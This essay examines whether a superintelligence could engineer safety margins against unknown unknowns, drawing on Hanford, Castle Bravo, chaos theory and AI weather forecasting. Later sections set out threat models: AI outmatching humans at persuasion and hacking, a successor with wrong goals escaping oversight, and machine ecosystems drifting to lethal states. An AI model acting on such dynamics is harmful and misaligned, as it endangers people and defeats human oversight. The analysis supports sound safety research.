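# Could a superintelligence reliably engineer its own safety margins? The problem of unknown unknowns

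## What safety margins protect against, and what they miss

A safety margin is the gap engineers leave between the conditions they expect a system to face and those at which it fails. They leave it because they know their knowledge is imperfect. For example, a load may be heavier than forecast, or a theory may omit something. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task, could set margins that reliably contain its own failures. Human engineers size margins by what they have observed or imagined, and the dispute is over whether this limit applies only to humans or to any designer.

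Nuclear engineers encountered the limits of safety margins early. At Hanford in 1944, a margin saved a reactor from a failure its designers had not expected. At Bikini Atoll in 1954, the planners of a bomb test also left a margin, but it did not protect the people on the neighbouring islands.

### Hanford, 1944

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the world's first large plutonium reactor. A reactor keeps running only if enough of the neutrons from each splitting uranium atom go on to split another, and everything else in the core, including the cooling water and the aluminium tubes around the fuel, absorbs some of them. The physicist Eugene Wigner planned 1,500 fuel tubes, but the chemical company Du Pont, which built the reactor, installed 2,004, according to both Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, and the Department of Energy's *B Reactor* page. Weinberg,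 who had worked on the design with Wigner, attributed the lower number partly to a shortage of uranium. In 1942 the two men had orders to make do with 200 tons, but more was available by the time Du Pont took over.

The reactor began to shut itself down within a few hours of starting up. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when one of the products of fission decays. Dale Babcock, a Du Pont chemist on the project, compared its tendency to capture neutrons, measured in barns, with that of other nuclei in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. The highest value known at the time was about 50,000 barns, and xenon-135's was about 3.5 million. The operators loaded more tubes to compensate. Bankoff, who also took part in the work, wrote in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that power held steady with around 1,950 tubes loaded, which left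 about fifty to spare.

The physicist John Wheeler had worried that some fission product might stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. He calculated that the reactor could tolerate one with an absorption cross-section of up to about 150,000 barns, three times the known record. He and Babcock travelled to Oak Ridge, where a smaller reactor was already running, to look for signs of such a poison. The operators had no well-calibrated way to follow the reaction through start-up and shutdown, so the visit produced nothing, and Babcock chose not to press them. Wheeler had anticipated the right kind of hazard, but the actual poison's cross-section was more than twenty times the limit he had calculated.

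Du Pont also did not add the tubes specifically to deal with xenon. Babcock recalled telling the manufacturing division that the reactor needed a general reserve because instrument holes, safety rods and slightly oversized tubes kept reducing the supply of spare neutrons. Bankoff describes one-third overcapacity as normal practice in chemical engineering and credits the Du Pont engineer Hood Worthington with insisting on it, while Babcock and Weinberg credit another engineer, George Graves. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists complained that the company was too cautious.

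The reserve worked because xenon removed neutrons and the extra fuel supplied more. If the graphite had swollen and pinched the tubes instead, the 504 extra tubes would have been vulnerable to the same problem.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released energy equal to 15 million tons (15 megatons) of TNT. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapons history, gives the designers' best guess as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. *66 years ago*, a short retrospective from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives the estimate as 6 to 7 megatons.

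The gap came from the lithium in the fuel. Between 37 and 40 percent of it was lithium-6, which the designers counted on to produce tritium for the fusion reaction. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which also produced tritium in the neutron flux of the explosion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as their example of a flawed model based on a sound theory, because the designers understood the relevant physics but left one of the reactions out of their calculation.

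*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the official history, found that the 15-megaton yield was "not a total surprise", although accounts of the test often blame a botched yield estimate for poisoning the islands. At the request of the task force running the test, Los Alamos had calculated a maximum possible yield of about 15 megatons to be "allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's rule was to protect people on the basis of the maximum yield and equipment on the basis of the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, a precaution that Kunkle and Ristvet think may have prevented deaths that day. The margin on yield was therefore large enough, even though the best estimate had omitted the reaction that produced the extra yield.

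The forecasters did not adequately allow for fallout from the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere where fine debris can stay aloft for a long time. They relied on the Mike test of 1952, a 10.4-megaton shot after which the measured contamination had been puzzlingly small. Before Mike, nobody knew how fallout from so large an explosion would behave, so planners had moved the population of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Because that precaution looked excessive after Mike and budgets were tight, the planners of the 1954 series set out to avoid evacuations altogether.

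Bravo's cloud carried pulverised reef, and radioactive material from its upper part fell within hours on the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, where about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation. A correct yield estimate would not have protected them. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that the height and shape of such a cloud depend only weakly on yield. A later 7-megaton shot in the series sent its cloud up to 94,000 feet, not much different from Bravo's. Before the test, naval scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and other researchers later repeated the exercise with Bravo's true yield. Both versions showed the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area.

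A margin can absorb an unforeseen failure only if the failure affects the quantity the designer left slack in. The Hanford reactor had spare neutrons, so it could absorb an unforeseen loss of neutrons. The Bravo planners had left room for a bigger explosion, but the islanders were harmed because the planners were wrong about where the debris would go.

### Why engineers use margins as well as probabilities

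Suppose an engineer expects a cable to carry 10 tonnes, and it breaks at 20. Its safety factor, strength divided by expected load, is 2, and its safety margin, the difference between them, is 10 tonnes. If the load rises to 17 tonnes, the cable holds. If rust removes a quarter of its strength, it breaks at 15 tonnes and can still carry the expected 10. If both happen together, it snaps. If the bolt anchoring it works loose, the load falls regardless of the safety factor.

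*Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), a philosopher's study of engineering practice, traces numerical safety factors to the nineteenth century. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of the term is from 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for metal under tension. Hansson reports that, in standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors allow for higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse material, imperfect theory of a failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. But he also notes that engineers usually choose a factor with one particular mechanism in mind, such as fatigue or permanent bending, and may set a different factor for each. As with Hanford and Bravo, whether a factor chosen against fatigue also covers something unknown is partly luck.

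An alternative to safety margins is probabilistic risk analysis, in which engineers calculate the probability of failure and build until it is low enough. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, consider it particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves. But they conclude that engineers should use it alongside safety factors, because some dangers can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

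Even dangers whose probabilities can be estimated cause trouble at the extremes. Suppose that records put the average load on the cable at 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. Three common curves, the normal, the gamma and the lognormal, can all have that average and spread, and a few dozen readings are often too few to tell them apart. Under all three, the chance of a load above 12 tonnes is 15 or 16 percent. At the breaking point of 20 tonnes, however, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal curve, 1 in 29,000 under the gamma and 1 in 6,300 under the lognormal. The estimate varies by a factor of more than five hundred depending on the curve, and the data barely constrain which curve to use. Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers keep using safety factors even for loads and materials, where in theory they would prefer probabilities.

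The other reason is that a calculation cannot easily correct for its own errors. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a mistake would be disastrous. Ord and colleagues make the related point that when an argument gives a very small probability, the chance that the argument is flawed can easily outweigh it.

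Lifeboats help however the water got in, while a thicker hull protects against only some causes. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles from the safety literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety margins are in the second group. The other groups contain methods that require less knowledge of how a failure happens, such as a dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver collapses for any reason. Hansson also describes independent barriers in series. The Swedish plan for nuclear waste, for example, puts a copper canister inside clay inside deep rock, so that the clay can hold the material if the copper fails for a reason the calculations left out. Evacuating the atolls before Bravo would have been a similar barrier, and it would have worked without anyone knowing why the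 fallout forecast was wrong. The planners had taken this precaution for Mike but dropped it because Mike went well.

Barriers loosen the limit on margins without removing it, since the designer still has to guess which way the harm will travel.

### Terms for what a designer does not know

A known unknown is a hazard that someone has identified but whose size or likelihood remains uncertain. Wheeler's fission-product poison was a known unknown because he could name it and put a ceiling on how much the reactor could tolerate, and he lacked only the measurement. An unknown unknown is missing from the designer's model, so the designer assigns it no probability at all. The tritium from lithium-7 was an unknown unknown in the Bravo yield estimate. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the terms famous in a 2002 press briefing, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens with a quotation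 from it.

Both labels depend on who the designer is. Lithium-7 behaved the same way in 1953 as it does now, and a physicist with the right measurement would have included that behavior in the model. A superintelligence's unknown unknowns are therefore whatever its own model would still be missing, and that list could be much shorter than ours.

Tail risk is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes, which lie at the far end, or tail, of a probability distribution. A large asteroid impact, the textbook case, is very unlikely in any given year but could kill more than a billion people. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) discusses such events together with "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for extreme events that are essentially unpredictable. Some tail risks are also unknown unknowns, but asteroid impacts are not, because astronomers understand asteroids quite well.

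In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an event falls off slowly as its size grows. Human height has a light tail, and no adult is five times the average height. Earthquake energy has a heavy tail. Each step up in magnitude makes a quake about ten times rarer and releases about 32 times as much energy, so if a designer doubles the energy a plan allows for, about 63 percent of the quakes that exceeded the old limit still exceed the new one. A safety factor of 2, which is generous for a cable, therefore adds little protection against earthquakes. Records are also a poor guide, because the next event may be much larger than any in a century of data.

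Model misspecification occurs when none of the hypotheses a reasoner considers is true. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, based on its temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin considered a range of ages, but all of them came from a model without radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered. More careful temperature readings would have narrowed his range, but it would still have excluded the true age. Misspecification is more dangerous than ordinary uncertainty because a reasoner can become steadily more confident while the right answer is not among the options.

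A system that could outdo Du Pont's reactor engineers, the Los Alamos theorists, lawyers and biologists at their own work would be a superintelligence. Its advantage has to extend across many fields, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. But a superintelligence need not know everything. In 1944, such a system might have reasoned much better than Wheeler about fission products and still have lacked a measurement of xenon-135.

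### Two designers

The question of whether advanced AI can have adequate margins splits according to who sets them.

Suppose first that humans set the margins. They would have to choose which quantities need a margin in a system that outperforms them. For a bridge, those quantities are familiar. For an AI, they might include the gap between the strongest attack it can mount on the computer system that confines it and the strongest attack that system can withstand, and the designers would have to estimate the strength of the AI's attack from tests. Rueß and Burton argue that even present AI strains traditional safety engineering, which assumes that a responsible human can take over, that the machine behaves predictably enough to test, and that its designers can fully describe its operating conditions in advance. An automatic emergency brake already violates the first assumption because it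 has to act faster than a driver can. In open traffic, it also encounters situations that no one wrote into the specification.

If the AI sets the margins for itself or for a successor it designs, the gap in ability between designer and system shrinks or disappears, and the designer may know far more about physics and software than any person. But if the AI's model of the world is missing something, the AI will probably use that same model to choose the margin and to check whether the margin is wide enough, and it may pass the omission on to the successor.

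These two questions can have different answers. Humans might manage to surround an AI with barriers that work whatever causes a failure, as lifeboats do, without understanding the AI. An AI might also size its own margins very well even though the humans who depend on them cannot confirm it.

On one view, no designer can size a margin against a hazard it has neither evidence of nor concepts for, so a superintelligence would still be surprised as the Bravo planners were, though less often. On the opposing view, a capable enough designer could find rare failures through theory, simulation and deliberate search before they happened, and leave enough general slack to cover the few it missed.

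## The case that no designer can guard against what it has never observed

People who expect even a superintelligence to run into serious surprises usually argue that any agent can learn facts by reading but acquires skill mostly by trying things, failing and adjusting. Reading shortens the process because books record other people's failures, so a student engineer can learn about metal fatigue without losing an aircraft. But books cannot record failures that have not happened yet. In 1944 no library held a measurement of how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, and the crew at Hanford learned of the effect when their reactor began shutting itself down.

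A superintelligence would start with the written record of human failures and whatever it could work out from them. It could also learn from simulated failures wherever it knew the rules completely. A chess program can lose to itself millions of times and improve, because a simulated chessboard behaves like a real one. But a simulated reactor behaves like a real one only as far as its equations are right. Simulation is nevertheless the main hope of people who think a capable system could foresee its own failures.

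An engineer who has mastered one task still has to learn from failure, because there is always a harder task. A client who has seen a bridge span 100 metres will want 300, and then a kilometre. For a superintelligence, the harder tasks are ones no human has attempted, so it has nobody else's failures to learn from and must apply what worked in familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. That works while the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Before Bravo, naval scientists scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion, and they went wrong because so small an explosion puts hardly any debris into the stratosphere. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, makes a similar point about machine learning in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). He writes that some features of the domain will be missing from the training data however good the learner is,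 so training cannot guarantee good performance afterwards.

The last step of the argument is that a system may lack the concepts it needs to recognise the limits of its competence. Suppose a mathematician far better than any human, with only the physical data available in 1890, is asked to check the safety of a large structure that alternates blocks of very pure graphite with lumps of uranium. Graphite was common then, and glassmakers already coloured glass with uranium. The mathematician would calculate the load on the floor, the risk of fire and the toxicity of the dust, and could put a generous margin on each. It would have no reason to consider a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity or the neutron. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction by stacking several hundred tons of graphite with about fifty tons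 of uranium and its oxide.

Nineteenth-century data already reflected some of the missing physics. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, which general relativity later explained, and a superhuman mathematician might have proposed relativity as a candidate explanation. But other candidates, such as an undiscovered planet near the Sun, would also have fitted the data, and choosing between them took new observations. There was almost no evidence about the atomic nucleus to reason from. The mathematician could still have suspected that the physics of 1890 was incomplete, but that suspicion would have applied equally to a graphite pile, a brick wall and a heap of coal, so it would have given no reason to allow a larger safety margin for the graphite.

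### The incompetence gap

An agent can start some tasks that it can't carry out reliably, and these tasks make up its incompetence gap. A chemist can make a new compound in an afternoon, but finding out whether it causes cancer takes years, so new compounds stay in the gap for a long time. As an agent becomes more capable, it can start more tasks and also carry out more of them reliably. The gap closes only if reliability grows faster than the power to act. The argument from learning gives a reason to doubt that it will, because reliability requires a history of failures, while a dangerous action may need only one attempt that half works.

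On this account, a safety margin is a decision to stay some distance inside the limit of reliable action. An agent that knows this limit only from past failures can estimate it well only for tasks like those it has done. It could stay safe by declining unfamiliar tasks, but that would rule out much of what people want a superintelligence for.

The size of the gap would depend on how much practical skill a better reasoner could extract from facts already on record. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out that people can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days. Existing scientific knowledge evidently extends well beyond the vaccines already built from it. But testing, manufacturing and approving the vaccine then takes a year or more, partly because nobody can predict its side effects from the design. By the argument from learning, a new kind of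 action carries a risk the agent cannot estimate, but that risk need not be large, and most new things people try go wrong in small ways.

### Prediction horizons

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some calculations will fail however intelligent the agent is, which would limit how far it could replace trial and error with calculation. Writing for the research group AI Impacts, they consider a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their example is chaotic systems, in which a tiny initial error grows exponentially until it overwhelms the forecast. Some error is unavoidable because instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, and quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both where a particle is and how fast it is moving.

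Heninger (2023) calculated how errors grow on an idealised pinball table with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. A ball that strikes a bumper slightly off target leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error is at least five times larger when it reaches the next bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, which is too large to predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

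The general rule, as Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, writes it, is

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε).

T is the prediction horizon, the time for which a forecast stays useful. ε is the starting error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, C is a constant, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If errors double every D days and C is 1, the rule becomes T = D × log₂(δ/ε), which is the number of doublings needed for the starting error to reach δ, multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

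Errors in forecasting the position and strength of storm systems double about every three days, according to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024). Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within 25 kilometres and can accept an error of 400 kilometres. The error reaches that limit after four doublings, so the forecast is useful for 12 days. Measurements a thousand times better would cut the starting error to 25 metres, which allows about ten more doublings and adds 30 days. The next thousandfold improvement would add only another 30. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error of about 10⁻³¹ metres, far smaller than an atom, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across.

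Real weather is probably even harder to forecast. Errors in single clouds double faster than errors in storm systems, and errors in the eddies inside a cloud double faster still. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. Palmer illustrates the limit with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 kilometres wide and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes captures smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, this adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarters. Even if the halving went on forever, the total would approach 14 days but never pass it.

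When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether this ceiling follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But he noted that a ceiling is consistent with the standard account of how turbulence spreads energy across eddies of different sizes.

Palmer also describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig, of the German Aerospace Center, compared pairs of forecasts that started from slightly different conditions, then cut the starting difference by a factor of 1,000. The small errors that remained grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in Pangu, an AI weather model. Palmer's explanation is that observations of the real atmosphere are too coarse to pin down small-scale motions, so small-scale errors are already near their maximum when a forecast begins, and the AI's training data contain no examples of their growth. A forecaster who relied on Pangu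 would conclude that better measurements extend the forecast much further than they do, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Learning from data can still improve forecasts of chaotic systems. Gilpin (2023), in *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems*, compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, each with only a few variables, and found that large machine-learning models predict them better than the reputation of chaos would suggest. In Ganguly's formula, a better model reduces the error that goes into the forecast but doesn't change λ, which is a property of the system.

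How much this matters for safety margins depends on what the designer needs to predict. A bridge designer needs to know how strong the worst storm in a century is likely to be, but not when it will come. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. Systems are harder to design for when their statistics drift unpredictably, or when they settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. In those cases, the designer cannot learn from past behaviour how bad things can get. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that markets and food webs are likely to be at least partly chaotic, and reports that chaos typically makes neurons unpredictable in less than a second. An AI working among people, companies and ecosystems would have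 to allow for all of these in its safety margins.

Ganguly goes further and argues that an agent cannot, in general, compute its own prediction horizon, because it would have to decide whether its forecasts stay accurate for every starting state and every length of time. Ganguly relates this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Ganguly's argument is a proof sketch, and it rules out only a method that works in every environment. An engineer needs much less, such as a cautious estimate for one machine.

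Weather services already estimate how far ahead they can forecast. They typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting points and watch how quickly the results spread apart. But the estimate depends on the model. If they ran Pangu with very small differences between starting points, the forecasts would spread apart too slowly, and the estimated horizon would be too long.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the argument from chaos, objects that the same argument applied to humans seems to show that people cannot plan either. Chaos would hold a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the regularity in the world, and nobody has shown that. This is a good objection to the claim that chaos would keep AI weak, and AI Impacts itself concedes that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos. The objection is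 weaker against the claim that an AI's safety margins would have holes, since human margins have them too. Critics in the pinball discussion add that fast correction can control a system nobody can forecast, as it does with the plasma in a fusion reactor.

### Substrate-needs convergence

A designer's limited foresight matters more the longer a system runs. The systems theorist Forrest Landry developed a long-run version of the argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, which Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have presented to a wider audience. It concerns AI that has become a self-sufficient ecosystem of machines, able to produce its own parts and rewrite its own code. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of the theory, evolutionary pressure would gradually shift such a system toward expanding itself, until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life.

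*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that an AI with almost any goal will pursue intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because they help with the goal. In substrate-needs convergence nobody has to want the outcome, including the AI. Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and Ellen's debate with a critic under *The Control Problem* supply the reasoning:

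1. The AI consists of a great many parts, in hardware and in code. It keeps copying, repairing and replacing them, and they vary.
2. It cannot track every effect its parts have on the world. Its sensors take in limited and noisy information, and its models have to be simpler than the world.
3. Some of the untracked effects help the parts that cause them to persist and spread, so those parts become more common whatever the AI intended.
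4. The conditions that suit machinery, such as extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and little oxygen or water, lie outside the range in which people can live.
5. Holding this selection in check takes more control than any system can have.

An AI that started out friendly to people would therefore still end up killing them through accumulated side effects. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, concludes that any attempt to use artificial general intelligence will eventually end all carbon-based life on the planet.

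The argument depends mostly on the claim that selection always outruns control, which several readers of Petillo's post identified as the crux. The post asserts this claim without proving it, and Petillo wrote that a proof was beyond its scope. When a reader asked for the proof, one of the theory's proponents answered that people would have to understand the shape of the argument before its formal version could be useful.

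The step also goes further than the other premises support. Even if no controller can track all the effects of its parts, it does not follow that every controller will miss a lethal one. Nobody tracks every molecule that leaves a factory, but a city can measure whether its air is breathable. Most things that could kill everybody have to act through air, water, food, temperature, radiation, disease or violence. A controller could monitor these and respond to changes without knowing which of its billions of parts caused them.

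The proponents' best answer is that a controller may not know which levels to monitor. One of them, in the discussion under Petillo's post, asks how anyone could know that a model covers every relevant aspect of the world. For example, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A controller that had monitored air, water and food in 1930 would have seen nothing wrong. But governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals, in time to avoid the worst damage. For the theory to hold, the AI's side effects would have to be lethal, outside what anyone was monitoring, and too fast or too entrenched to reverse once someone noticed.

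A critic in the same discussion suspects that the argument relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, but Petillo denies this. The chance of long-term survival depends on whether control improves. If a machine ecosystem has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of drifting into a lethal state, people have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000. If the yearly risk instead halves every century because the AI learns to correct itself, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent. The premises about untracked effects and selection are compatible with either case.

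Living bodies offer some evidence on whether control can keep up. A cancer is a line of cells that multiplies at the body's expense, which is the kind of selection the theory describes. Elephants have roughly a hundred times as many cells as people, yet they die of cancer less often because they have evolved extra defences, so control can grow with the number of parts. But elephants acquired those defences over many generations in which the less protected animals died. A planet-wide machine ecosystem couldn't acquire defences this way because it would have no population of rivals.

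Ellen's critic accepts that the considerations are serious but sees them as evidence that the problem is unsolvable in practice, a weaker claim than logical impossibility. The critic also suggests that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even on geological timescales. Ellen replies that if the problem is unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Another reader of Petillo's post asks why an AI that cared about people would not notice the danger, as its human critics have, and shut itself down. A proponent answers that the AI might have other goals by then.

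### Fallible and still overwhelming

Being prone to mistakes would not necessarily make an AI less dangerous, because fallible agents can be overwhelmingly powerful. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, contained a gap that took more than a year to repair, but errors of that kind do not help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. An AI could likewise make mistakes at the frontier of physics and still outmatch people at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers.

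Supporters of the learning argument accept this, and think it makes the outlook worse. Even a superintelligence that meant no harm might kill people by accident, through an experiment in physics or biology that only it could have attempted. If it did mean harm, its fallibility might protect people for a while, because an early plan could fail, but it would soon be able to defeat them reliably. Accidents would continue, because they come from tasks at the edge of its abilities, and those tasks would involve increasingly powerful technologies. People might not recognise an error in time to intervene, or at all.

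The risk may be greatest early on. The first AI with superhuman engineering skill might have poor judgement about what to build. If it designed a successor, it could get the successor's goals wrong without understanding enough to notice, and the successor would be more capable than both its maker and the people overseeing it.

### Why operators might run an unreliable system

An operator could confine an AI to tasks it has proved it can do, but that would give up much of the reason for building it. Many of the most valuable tasks, such as designing a new drug, a fusion plant or a faster chip, are ones nobody has managed before, and the AI's reliability on them is unknown.

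In the discussion of his post, Petillo argues that competition makes adaptive technology obligatory, because anyone who does not use it falls behind those who do. A firm that waits for proof of reliability may lose customers to one that does not wait.

Operators also bear only part of the loss. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $10 billion by using a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. With an expected net gain of $9 billion, it has a financial reason to use the system even if no one there is reckless or misinformed.

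Good luck can also weaken precautions. The planners of the 1954 nuclear tests dropped the evacuation of nearby atolls because the Mike shot had gone well, and each year without an AI disaster would probably look like evidence that precautions are excessive. Once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on an AI, operators may also find it harder to withdraw than it would have been to hold back before release.

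The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts instead that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. It also calls superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. Firms have strong reasons to avoid ruinous accidents, but those reasons are not always enough, as a proponent of substrate-needs convergence argues with the example of Boeing. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and its regulator tightened their procedures, but a panel covering an unused door later blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

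An AI might recognise its own incompetence gap and become reluctant to take on some of the work people gave it. An operator that was losing business to a bolder rival would then have a reason to train the reluctance away.

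## The case that a capable enough system can foresee rare failures

An operator would have less reason to worry about a bold system that could work out how it might fail before it acted. Some people think a capable enough system could do this. They grant that nobody can learn from a failure before it happens, but engineers already plan for some failures that have never happened, such as when they design dams and nuclear plants to withstand rainstorms heavier than any on record. A much better engineer might extend this kind of foresight a long way.

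### Simulations built from identical parts

The boldest claim is that mistakes would almost disappear above some level of intelligence, because a superintelligence would learn from simulations as well as from the real world. Supporters of this claim think a simulation can generalise much better than a formula fitted directly to past events, because it has fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) to estimate from data.

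Suppose a bridge consists of 200 identical steel bars that meet at 50 joints. An engineer who knew nothing about steel could load the joints one at a time, measure how far every joint sinks, and fit a formula. The formula would need 2,500 coefficients, one for each pairing of a loaded joint with a measured one. It would never predict a collapse, because the data contain none. It would predict only a deeper sag, however large the load.

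A second engineer could pull on a single bar in a laboratory until it broke, measuring its stiffness and its strength. The stiffness, combined with the bridge's layout and the laws of mechanics, determines all 2,500 coefficients. Knowing the strength as well, the engineer could simulate a collapse nobody has seen, in which one bar breaks and its neighbours take up the load and break in turn. A bridge with 20,000 bars would need a far longer formula but the same two measurements.

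*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post whose writer disclaims any expertise, argues that a simulation containing millions of identical objects may have a millionfold fewer independent parameters than an equally complex model fitted directly to data, so it needs far less data. The writer proposes that researchers simulate chemistry, train a less compute-intensive model to copy the result, use that model to simulate proteins, and continue up through cells to a whole brain. This is conditional on the real world having "the same shape" as the simulation.

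Steel doesn't always meet that condition. Many steels turn brittle in the cold, so a strength measured in a warm laboratory may be too high for a bridge in winter. Brittle steel was one reason several welded American cargo ships cracked in two during the Second World War. Omitting an effect from a calculation can be just as bad. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, calculated the steady push of the wind and made the bridge strong enough to resist it. They did not account for how a twisting deck changes the airflow around it, which can make the twisting worse. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour tore it apart.

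A superhuman engineer would probably have caught the problem with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, since physicists had known the laws of airflow for a century and a good enough simulation would have included the air. Such cases support the optimists' argument, but it is much weaker for the graphite pile in 1890, when the neutron was unknown and could not have been included in a simulation.

The argument also fails for an AI checking a successor smarter than itself. A simulation detailed enough to reveal what the successor would do has to reason as well as the successor, so running it amounts to building the successor. The AI could test weaker versions and extrapolate, but it would then again be guessing about an unfamiliar case from familiar ones.

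### Forecasting weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is a practical way to test how well a system anticipates events more extreme than those it learned from. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the air, and the same equations apply when a temperature passes the old record. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect them to struggle with record-breaking events.

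*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke records from 1979 to 2017. The records were the most extreme heat, cold and wind for each place on land in each calendar month, and 2020 alone had about 163,000 new heat records. Most of the AI models beat the leading physics-based model on ordinary days, but all of them did worse than it on the record-breaking ones. Their errors also grew with the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be.

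Two studies from October 2026 suggest that much of this came from the kind of forecast the models made. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier AI models each produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 and 42 degrees are equally likely, it forecasts 40, which is too low when the temperature reaches 42. The study compared four AI systems that produce a range of forecasts with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on records set in 2022. The AI systems did better on heat and cold at almost every margin and at nearly all lead times from two to ten days. As the margin widened, their advantage grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records, but shrank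 for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage on record-breaking heat in every region, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it.

A system that has learned only from the past can give sensible probabilities to events beyond the local record. But a temperature that is new to one valley may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres further south, and the AI systems had learned from the whole globe. Zhang and colleagues mention that one AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and that such predictions may be possible when an event resembles past extremes from other regions. The tests therefore cover weather that is new to a place, which is easier to anticipate than a new kind of weather.

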